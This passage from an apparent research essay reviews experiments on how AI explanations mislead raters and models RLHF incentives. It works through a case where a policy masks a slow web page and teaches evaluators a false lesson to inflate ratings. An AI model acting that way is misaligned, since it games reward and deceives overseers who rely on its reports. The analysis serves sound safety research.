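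Explanations influenced the experts more when they confirmed what the experts already believed. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it matched the expert's own estimate of whether an attribute raised or lowered the price. They estimated influence on a scale from 0 (experts ignored the explanations) to 1 (experts adopted them completely). Influence was 0.30 for conflicting explanations and 0.47 for confirming ones. When experts had been confident in their first estimate, the figures were 0.15 and 0.45. When they had been unsure, there was no clear difference between the two.

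The investors had behaved similarly. They gave agreeableness less weight while they could see bars that counted against it, and returned to their earlier view when the bars were removed. If people who rate AI outputs behave the same way, explanations will reinforce their mistakes more easily than correct them, and the most effective misleading explanations will build on rules the raters already partly believe.

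Of the results in these experiments, those from Chemnitz are the most like an evaluator applying the false rule about fast web pages to other work. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had linked a high Green vote to about €650 more per square metre and a low one to about €610 less. Experts who had seen these explanations priced the Chemnitz flat about a third lower than unaided experts when the Green vote was low, and about a sixth higher when it was high. The difference came mainly from experts whose beliefs about the Green vote had changed the most.

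The size of this carry-over is uncertain. Each Chemnitz average comes from a small part of a sample of 153, and the result for districts with a high Green vote is only suggestive (p < 0.1). Chance may have exaggerated the drop of about €1,600 in districts with a low Green vote, since it is more than twice the effect shown in the explanations, even though Chemnitz is a cheaper market. The experts' estimates changed without becoming clearly more or less accurate. The experts also priced the Chemnitz flat soon after the main task, so the experiment tested whether beliefs spread to new cases but not how long they last.

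### False headlines with reasons attached

Unlike LIME and SHAP, which summarise a calculation, a language model can write a fluent argument for either side of a question, whether or not any calculation supports it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3 to complete the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because" for true and false news headlines. They called an explanation honest if it defended the right answer and deceptive if it defended the wrong one. After filtering out weaker text, they kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

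In the experiment, 589 people rated 20 headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. Some people saw only a label, true or false, and others saw the label with an explanation. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback. The coefficients in the published regression, which covers 11,780 ratings, add up to these averages:

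| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect came from the label. Replacing a correct label with a wrong one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by about a point. Deceptive explanations moved both averages another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. This was enough to make people find false headlines slightly more believable than true ones.

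Danry and colleagues report the added effect of deceptive explanations as 0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones. Both figures exceed a quarter of a point in magnitude because they also include the shift in the right direction that honest explanations produced. The −0.72 is also measured relative to the 0.32, so the net figure for true headlines is −0.40.

They also found that deceptive explanations moved ratings further than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that novelty may be the reason, as it is for the spread of false news. But they did not preregister this comparison, and a simpler possibility is that people who already lean towards the right answer have much more room to move when the feedback disagrees with them than when it agrees.

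In the experiment, deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when their reasoning was logically invalid (by 0.35 points, p = 0.02). Invalid reasoning made no clear difference when the explanation argued against a true headline. An explanation is logically valid if the label it supports must be right whenever the explanation is true. For example, "All mammals give birth to live young" is a valid reason to believe the false claim that no mammal lays eggs, although the reason is itself false. "Most mammals have fur" is true, but it is an invalid reason because the claim doesn't follow from it.

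Danry and colleagues take this as a reason to teach people logic. That would help readers spot invalid arguments, but not false premises. If raters penalise only the flaws they can see, training a model on their ratings would favour valid arguments from false premises over invalid ones.

Other likely protections did not help much. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe false headlines that came with a deceptive explanation. Trust in AI made people more likely to accept wrong labels, but did not increase the effect of the explanations.

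The result also depended on the subject. When another 610 people judged trivia statements, wrong labels had even larger effects than with headlines, and explanations had no clear further effect. In both cases, people judged whether a single statement was true. Danry and colleagues did not test whether people drew a general rule from an explanation or changed their minds about what causes what.

### Newer language models

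Researchers have since run similar experiments with models much stronger than GPT-3, but most of these studies measure something other than causal beliefs. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations from a language model raised people's trust in an AI system and their sense of understanding it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested beliefs about the AI itself. When 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers, seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out that many studies record only whether people switch sides, and so miss smaller shifts in belief.

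*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) comes closer to measuring a causal belief. Participants worked on debugging problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and took a quiz testing their understanding of the problem before and after. The less sycophantic chatbot seems to have strengthened people's correct beliefs. The more sycophantic one also led people towards more accurate beliefs, but left them less convinced. This experiment varied how the chatbot behaved, whereas Tešić and Hahn varied whether people saw an explanation. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated their comparison with explanations that a language model writes freely.

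The largest recent study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for the theory or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed with the model moved in the same direction.

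Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points with the standard model to 4.6, partly because the model then sometimes argued against the theory instead. But belief still rose in the conversations with the most accurate claims, which suggests that the model misled people by choosing which true facts to mention, as the speaker does in Burkovskaya and Starkov's theory. Immediately telling people that the AI had misled them and rebutting its false claims brought belief below its starting level.

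*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) offers evidence on how long such changes last. After talking to a chatbot about the financial misconception they held most strongly, people believed it less. The fall was about 30 points larger than for neutral statements, on a scale from −100 to 100, and belief was still lower ten days later. The chatbot was correcting errors, but Costello and colleagues found that false claims can be about as persuasive as true ones. A false belief gained from a chatbot might therefore last just as long if nobody corrects it, though neither study tested this.

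A changed belief also doesn't always change what people do. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. But the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting their theory rose by only four to nine percentage points with these models, and none of these increases was statistically clear. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to argue for the theories, and belief in them fell. People may be more careful in public than in private. Rating an AI's output is usually private and carries little risk of embarrassment, so beliefs may affect ratings more than they affected willingness to share these posts.

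## Experiments on reliance and ratings

An evaluator's belief affects training only if it changes the judgement they record, which may be a verdict, such as accepting an answer as correct, or a quality score. Researchers who study how people use AI advice have measured both, and they call accepting an AI's wrong answer overreliance. Few of their experiments asked what people believed about causes, so the results are better evidence of how explanations change verdicts and scores than of why.

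### Equal ratings for right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer presented as coming from "Theta", a prototype similar to ChatGPT. Participants did not know that the researchers had prepared all the answers in advance and made half of them wrong.

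Some answers were a single sentence. Others also had a paragraph of explanation, three links to web pages (which the paper calls sources), or both. To get explanations for wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct. After seeing Theta's answer, participants gave their own and rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified its answer.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Justification rating when right | Justification rating when wrong |
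|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. On its own, the second increase is small enough that it could be chance. But explanations raised agreement overall, with no clear sign that the effect depended on whether the answer was right. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations, probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so many participants would have picked the wrong answer without Theta.

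The ratings changed much more than the verdicts did. An explanation roughly doubled the justification rating for both right and wrong answers. Among answers with an explanation and no sources, the right ones scored 0.01 points higher than the wrong ones.

This is the study's most important result for training. If developers fitted a reward model to these ratings, a response would gain almost three points for including an explanation and nothing for being right. A policy can explain any answer, but finding the right one may be hard or beyond its ability, so the easiest way to earn reward would be to explain everything. Once every response had an explanation, training would favour the explanations people liked best, and these averages give no reason to think those would accompany the right answers.

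Raters in RLHF usually judge a whole response, often against another one, and they can mark down an answer they know is wrong, however well it reads. But Kim and colleagues' participants mostly didn't know when an answer was wrong. They agreed with 83% of the wrong answers that had only an explanation, so their overall ratings of those answers would probably have been similar to their justification ratings.

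All of this could happen without changing anyone's beliefs about the world. Some participants complained that one-sentence answers felt incomplete, and no group saw extra text without an explanation, so part of the increase may come from participants giving answers credit for looking thorough.

Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers without an explanation, but only 28% of those with one.

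### Sources and contradictions

Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. They also made ratings more accurate, with right answers scoring 0.55 points higher than wrong ones whether or not there was also an explanation. A policy trained on these ratings would therefore gain from being right only if its answers came with sources.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who opened at least one reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who opened none. Those who clicked may simply have been more careful, but the links they opened were also real and mostly accurate. A policy that learned to add links because they raise ratings might add less reliable ones. Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources also undid much of the sources'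 benefit, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

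Participants gave the contradictory explanations an average justification rating of 5.13, compared with 5.59 for the consistent ones. Wrong answers without an explanation averaged about 3.4. Training on these ratings would reward a policy for giving a contradictory explanation for a wrong answer rather than none, and would reward it slightly more for removing the contradiction while keeping the wrong answer. Danry and colleagues found something similar with logically invalid explanations, where people also penalised a visible flaw.

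In a smaller study before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use the real ChatGPT, which lets users ask follow-up questions. When its first answer was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. Encouraging them to ask more questions, all answered by the same system, made little difference, and they kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases.

### What a rating of "helpful" measures

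In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. High school graduates judged whether an AI system had correctly answered each of eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The system was right on half of them, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

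The model DeepSeek R1 produced the answers. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering. A third saw an argument that the answer was correct, written afterwards by a different model.

The after-the-fact arguments raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74% and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. The share of correct judgements rose from 54% to 58% with the arguments and to 60% with the reasoning traces. These results are more favourable to the explanations than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that they persuade without informing. But with 25 people in each group, the differences are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion either way.

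Participants were also asked whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the after-the-fact arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though the arguments came from a model that had played no part in reaching the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that human judgement of an explanation measures its persuasiveness seems to apply here.

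When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. A helpful rating mostly meant that the trace had convinced the participant. A developer who used such ratings to choose between explanations would be selecting the ones that convince people, with little benefit to accuracy.

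### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested explanations designed to win trust. A language model wrote the explanations in a range of styles, and 205 people each rated their trust in 40 answers to multiple-choice questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong and came with an explanation defending them, while the other ten were right and came with a valid explanation.

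Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap, for a given question and style of explanation, as

gap = average trust in the wrong answer, with an explanation defending it − average trust in the right answer, with an ordinary explanation.

The name is a little misleading. A gap of zero means that people trust a wrong answer exactly as much as a right one, not that they are well calibrated. The gap is large and negative when people can tell the two apart, and positive when they trust the wrong answer more.

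The gap also doesn't measure how much trust the explanation added. Both the answer and the explanation differ between the two averages, and no group saw the answers without explanations. A gap near zero could arise because the explanations were persuasive or because people had no idea which answers were right.

The paper's main finding is that participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, rating them 4.53 and 4.59 respectively, a gap of −0.06. This covers only the roughly 65% of answers for which participants named the explanation as the reason for their rating. The gap was about −0.37 across all answers, and −1.29 when participants named their own knowledge as the reason.

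Sorting the answers by reason probably makes people look easier to fool than they were. Someone who sees through a bad explanation is likely to name their own knowledge as the reason, so that success isn't counted in the explanation group. It is safer to use the figure for all answers, where people could tell right answers from wrong ones, but only by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

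The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Type of question | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
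| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

Participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones on hard questions and on questions about medicine or business. Fan and colleagues suggest that people are more vulnerable in subjects that rest on facts than in those that rest on reasoning or interpretation. But history also involves many facts, and a simpler possible explanation is that participants knew more about history and politics than about medicine.

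Younger people and those with less formal education were worse at telling correct content from incorrect content. The gap was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and −1.07 for the small group aged 65 and over. It was −0.19 for people without a degree and close to −0.6 for those with a bachelor's or master's degree.

Fan and colleagues also count people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable. Those participants gave wrong answers fairly high trust, averaging 4.61, but they trusted right answers more, at 5.78. That gap of −1.17 is one of the largest in the study, so by the paper's own measure they were better than most at telling right answers from wrong ones.

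People generally trusted explanations that read like neutral expert writing more than flattering or emotional ones. If ratings rise with trust, training on them would not necessarily produce anything a rater would recognise as manipulation.

Trust carried over very little from one question to the next. It was 0.37 points higher when the current answer was right, but whether the previous answer had been right made a difference of only 0.01. Over the whole session trust drifted down by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over 40 questions. (The paper also reports that trust fell steeply after long runs of answers that participants had seen through. But it identifies those runs by the participants' own low ratings, so they partly pick out people who rate everything low.)

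This result is good evidence that a bad explanation does little to change trust in the AI's next answer. But because the questions came in random order from many subjects, a false rule learned from one explanation would rarely have applied to the next question. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether beliefs about the world carry over, as they seemed to when Bauer and colleagues' property experts priced a flat in a new city.

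### When explanations help people catch errors

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's work or accept its answer, and they weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

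In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving a 50 by 50 maze takes much longer than following a coloured line and watching for a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so the saving in effort may have to be large before people change what they do.

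In later experiments in the series, overreliance fell further when the path was easy to check than when participants had to trace a written list of turns. It also fell when correct answers earned more money.

Mazes also differ from most questions in that no path to a wrong exit can be flawless. The explanation works as a proof, so anyone who follows it to the end will find the mistake. An explanation of a wrong answer about Brazil can be consistent throughout, because false claims can fit together. The researchers also made sure that the AI's mistakes were always visible, whereas training on ratings would not reward a policy for showing its errors so clearly.

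Text explanations can also help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were higher than with any of the study's three other kinds of support, which included explanations by experts. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer.

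Participants also rated the language model's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust. Favourable ratings accompanied better judgement here, the reverse of what Palod and colleagues found for reasoning traces. The explanations may have helped because LSAT questions ask about arguments and passages that are printed in full, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text.

### Fact-checking with the evidence one click away

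Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested what happens when people can easily see the evidence behind an AI's verdict. They showed 208 online workers eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false and a score for how certain the system was. Participants could click to see two evidence documents on the same screen. They had five minutes per claim to either use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

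One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the rest saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. The groups used wrong verdicts 39%, 32% and 36% of the time, respectively, but chance could easily produce these differences. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not clearly increase reliance on the AI.

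The most likely reason is that participants read the evidence. Almost two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. The documents were on the same screen, so they took less effort to check than links to outside websites, and the explanations referred directly to passages that participants could look up. The task may also have seemed more serious than a set of trivia questions.

Even so, explanations replaced some of the checking. People without an explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less.

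Participants rated how useful the explanation (or the restated verdict) had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without a real explanation, the average rating was 0.92 points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The difference was 0.71 points with explanations of the verdict and 0.60 with explanations of certainty. This narrowing may be due to chance, and nothing similar appears in Kim and colleagues' ratings. Right verdicts still received higher ratings by a useful margin, which happened in Kim and colleagues' study only when sources were present.

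Warren and colleagues edited the explanations for consistency and told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants could also decline to accept a verdict without saying what was wrong with it. Someone rating AI outputs for training, by contrast, may have no reliable documents to consult and usually has to choose a score or a winner.

### What separates the cases

Mixed results are normal in this field. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments designed to measure whether people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. They classed the interventions' effect as positive in seven studies, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six.

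Much of the variation comes from how hard the explanations were to check. They were most useful for exposing errors when people could compare them with something independent and close at hand, such as a maze or a printed passage, and they made wrong answers most convincing when people could compare them only with their own memory.

But making errors easy to check is not enough, because people also have to look for them, and a fluent explanation gives them little reason to. A careful reader could have caught the three contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment without looking anything up, yet participants agreed with those answers about 70% of the time. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar, in which partial explanations reduced overreliance on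 wrong suggestions. A partial explanation is in one sense harder to check, since the reader has to work out the rest, but it may help because a reader who has started on the task can notice a mistake.

Expertise helps mainly by making answers easier to check. When Palod and colleagues' participants saw only the AI's answer, those who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem. But experience in a field offers less protection than knowing the answer. The professionals in Bauer and colleagues' study readily accepted explanations that confirmed what they already thought. There is also little evidence about trained raters, because the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

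The effect of time is harder to isolate, because people who care more about being right also take longer. Kim and colleagues' participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source, and about one minute when they could have opened one but didn't. Being watched may matter as much as having time. People opened sources in 64% of cases in the preliminary study, where a researcher was on a video call, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

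The pay in Palod and colleagues' study allows a rough estimate of how much checking a bonus can justify. Participants earned $3 for about 20 minutes, or 15 cents a minute, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. Someone who accepted every answer would be right half the time, so checking perfectly would add an average of 12.5 cents per problem. That equals the base pay for 50 seconds of work, and few people can check a hard physics problem that quickly.

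By the same calculation, raters gain less from checking as AI systems improve. If the system were right 95% of the time, a perfect check would add 1.25 cents, which pays for five seconds of the rater's time. A rater paid this way would do best to accept every answer, including the one in 20 that is wrong. If pay depended instead on agreeing with other raters, a rater who reported an error the others had missed would lose money.

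## When a policy gains more from changing beliefs than from doing the task

An assistant that has to speed up a web page can earn a high rating by repairing the slow query. It can also earn one by serving a saved copy of the page, if the evaluator believes that a fast page must have been repaired. Training favours whichever earns the higher rating, and we can use Lang and colleagues' model of RLHF to work out which does. They designed the model for evaluators who see only part of what an AI does, so it has to be extended to cover explanations.

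### Rating what seems to have happened

Let s be everything that happened while the AI worked, o the part that the evaluator sees, and G(s) the true value of what happened. Different events can produce the same o, so the evaluator holds a belief B(s | o), which gives each of them a probability. Lang and colleagues assume that people rate by expected value under this belief:

Score(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

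where the sum runs over every possible s. When people compare two runs, the difference between the scores sets the chance that they prefer one to the other, through the same kind of formula that InstructGPT's reward model uses.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Each preference probability corresponds to exactly one difference in score. With unlimited comparisons, and provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, the reward model would therefore recover all the scores (up to a constant, which doesn't affect training). But these scores measure how good each run looked. Training then favours the policy π with the highest

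J_obs(π) = the average of Score(o) over the runs that π produces,

when the developers wanted the highest

J(π) = the average of G(s) over the same runs.

For each run, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the score exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which the score falls short of the true value, or zero if it doesn't. If every answer is worth 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and evaluators are always certain of their verdicts, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted.

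Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults, both relative to a policy that is best by true value:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

Hiding an error message is an example of deceptive inflation. Overjustification can occur when an assistant installs a software package that prints nothing if the installation succeeds. An evaluator who suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the step will give silent successes low ratings. The assistant then learns to print a long log to prove it did the work, even though the evaluator would rather not read it.

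The paper's main theorem also assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. A policy that maximises J_obs but not J must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that maximises J but not J_obs.

The proof is short. At least one of the two errors is zero for every run, so Score − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

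The policy that looks best to evaluators has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that is actually best, so switching to it increases the left side of the equation. The right side must increase too, which means that overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

The theorem does not establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or how much value is lost when it does. It also applies to policies that fully maximise the score, whereas real training stops earlier and penalises drift from the starting policy. Lang and colleagues trained small policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and in the hidden-error example the policy began hiding errors at exactly the level of trust their formula predicted. Because the evaluator was simulated, the result confirms the algebra but is not evidence about how people rate.

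### Letting the belief depend on an explanation

In this model, the AI's own reports don't affect what the evaluator sees, and the evaluator's way of judging never changes. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the model also counts value only during the interaction and ignores what happens to the user afterwards.

To include an explanation e, the belief has to depend on it:

Score(o, e) = Σ B(s | o, e) × G(s).

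Lang and colleagues do not take this step, and the rest of the argument about explanations extends their model beyond what they proved. For a single rating, the extension is small. Their theorem allows the evaluator to hold any belief, and the explanation can be treated as another event that the evaluator observed, so the proof works as before.

Once an explanation changes how the evaluator judges later outputs, the same output would receive different scores depending on what the evaluator had read earlier, so there would be no single set of scores for the reward model to recover.

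### The web page in numbers

Suppose an attempt at a real repair of a slow page succeeds with probability 0.6. A successful repair is worth 10, and a failed one is worth 0 and leaves the page slow. Masking the delay with a saved copy always produces a fast page and is worth 2. The true expected value of attempting the repair is therefore 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 2 for masking.

The evaluator sees only whether the page is fast, and gives probability q to the idea that a fast page has been repaired. A slow page scores 0, and a fast page scores

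10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q.

If q is 0.5, a fast page scores 6. Masking earns 6 every time, while attempting the repair earns an average of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. If an explanation then convinces the evaluator that fast pages have no remaining faults, and q rises to 0.9, a fast page scores 9.2. Masking now earns 9.2, while attempting the repair earns an average of 5.52.

Masking is deceptive inflation by Lang and colleagues' definitions. At q = 0.5 its average overestimation error is 4, compared with 0 for attempting the repair. It also counts as overjustification, because the evaluator underrates successful repairs and a policy that never repairs anything has none to underrate. The name is a poor one for such cases, since nobody has justified anything, but one of the paper's own simulations received both labels for a similar reason.

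In this example, masking earns more than repair whatever the evaluator believes. Even at q = 0, when the evaluator is sure that every fast page is masked, masking earns 2 and repair earns 1.2. The lesson increases the reward for masking, but masking would earn more than repair even without it.

A lesson can determine the outcome if the policy has another option, such as attempting the repair and attaching a query timing that proves the repair worked. Suppose the extra time this option takes cuts the value of a success from 10 to 9, and the evaluator recognises a page with this proof as repaired. The average score and the true value are then both 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

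| Policy | True value | Score at q = 0.3 | Score at q = 0.5 | Score at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the delay | 2 | 4.4 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Attempt the repair | 6 | 2.64 | 3.6 | 5.52 |
| Attempt the repair and prove it | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

With a sceptical evaluator (q = 0.3), a proven repair scores highest. This is overjustification, since the proof lowers the true value from 6 to 5.4, but the loss is modest and the repair is real. Once q passes 0.425, masking scores higher. A lesson that raises the sceptic's q from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore switches the highest-scoring behaviour from a proven repair to a saved copy, and the true value falls from 5.4 to 2. An unproven repair also now scores slightly higher than a proven one, so the policy no longer gains from proving its repairs.

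The example leaves out the policy of attempting the repair and masking the delay only if the repair fails. Its true value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, the highest of all. But the page is always fast, so this policy scores the same as masking alone. Ratings would therefore not favor attempting the repair first, and if masking alone is easier to learn, training would probably settle on it.

### A claim about one page and a lesson about all of them

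An assistant could raise q with a claim about one output or with a general lesson. If either one moves q from 0.5 to 0.9, a claim such as "I removed the slow query from this page" adds 3.2 points to that page, and the next fast page starts again at 6. A lesson such as "A page that loads at once has no fault left" adds 3.2 points to every fast page that the evaluator rates for as long as they believe it.

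The lesson is also harder to disprove than the claim. An evaluator could refute the claim by looking at the query, but if they find a fast page with a slow query behind it, they may treat that page as an exception to the lesson.

In training like InstructGPT's, the reward model scores each response on its own text, so a response gets no extra reward for making the evaluator rate other responses more generously. Whether a policy can benefit from this effect across repeated ratings depends on how developers collect feedback and train on it.

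If the evaluator is choosing between two fast pages, the lesson adds 3.2 points to both and the preference stays the same. The lesson matters when a fast page competes with something else, such as a response that admits, "This hides the delay but doesn't cure it." An evaluator who believes the admission scores that response at 2. A masked page without the admission beats it by 4 points at q = 0.5, and by 7.2 once the lesson has raised q to 0.9. So the penalty for honesty grows even when neither response repeats the lesson.

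The driving study by Dandekar and colleagues comes closest to testing whether one message can affect a series of later ratings. Some participants first watched a video of the car driving safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015).

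The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The analysis includes only the 46 people per group who remained after quality checks, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The video also changed beliefs about the car's skill, so the study doesn't show that a lesson about causes would carry over in the same way.

Dandekar and colleagues think showing people such videos could improve RLHF, provided the videos are representative of the system's behavior. Causal lessons can be judged in a similar way. The lesson "Fast pages are usually repaired" is fair if it is true of the pages the evaluator will later rate, but harmful if the policy mostly masks.

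### What the incentive needs

For training to reward a policy for changing beliefs instead of doing the task better, explanations have to change evaluators' beliefs and ratings, and training has to find the explanations that do so. A general lesson also has to last until later ratings. The web-page example adds two conditions:

1. A poor output can look the same as a good one, and telling them apart takes more effort than the evaluator will spend.
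2. The policy often fails at the real task. If a repair works with probability p, masking leads by (1 − p) × (2 + 8q). The lead is 2.4 points when p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, and it disappears when p = 1.

A policy that can always repair the page scores the same whether it repairs the page or masks the problem, so neither option gives it an advantage. The incentive to mask should therefore be strongest on tasks at the edge of what a model can do, which are often also hard for evaluators to check.

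Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns policies at the end of training, while Shapira and colleagues show which way a policy moves before then. Suppose the starting policy masks one time in ten and attempts a repair otherwise, and β, the strength of training in Shapira and colleagues' formula, is 0.5. If we apply the formula to each option's average score, training raises the share of masking from 10% to about 27% when q is 0.5, and to about 41% when q is 0.9. Belief in the lesson speeds up the shift toward masking even where training would have favored masking anyway.

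When training is strong, a behaviour spreads if responses that contain it have a higher average of e^(βr), where r is the score, rather than a higher average score. This gives extra weight to very high scores, so a misleading explanation that usually fails but occasionally earns an exceptional score could spread even if its average score is below that of honest explanations.

Removing the incentive would not guarantee an honest model. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun shone, which its developers have no instrument to measure. The AI could learn to report what it believes, or to give the answers its evaluators would judge to be true. Both policies receive the same reward when the evaluators are right. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training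 method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest policy, even if all the feedback is correct, so training could produce either one. When evaluators make systematic mistakes, the dishonest policy receives more reward.

### The evaluator who knows the policy

One could object that a sensible evaluator would expect some masking and mark down fast pages. In support of this, Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs(π) = J(π) if the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves, knows how the environment works and reasons by Bayes' rule. Such an evaluator may misjudge individual runs, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

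In the web-page example, an evaluator who knows that the policy always masks gives every fast page a 2. An evaluator who knows that the policy always attempts a repair gives fast pages a 10 and slow pages a 0, for an average of 6. Repair now correctly scores higher than masking, 6 to 2. An evaluator who knows what the policy does learns nothing from an explanation that the policy attaches to every fast page, so the lesson has no effect.

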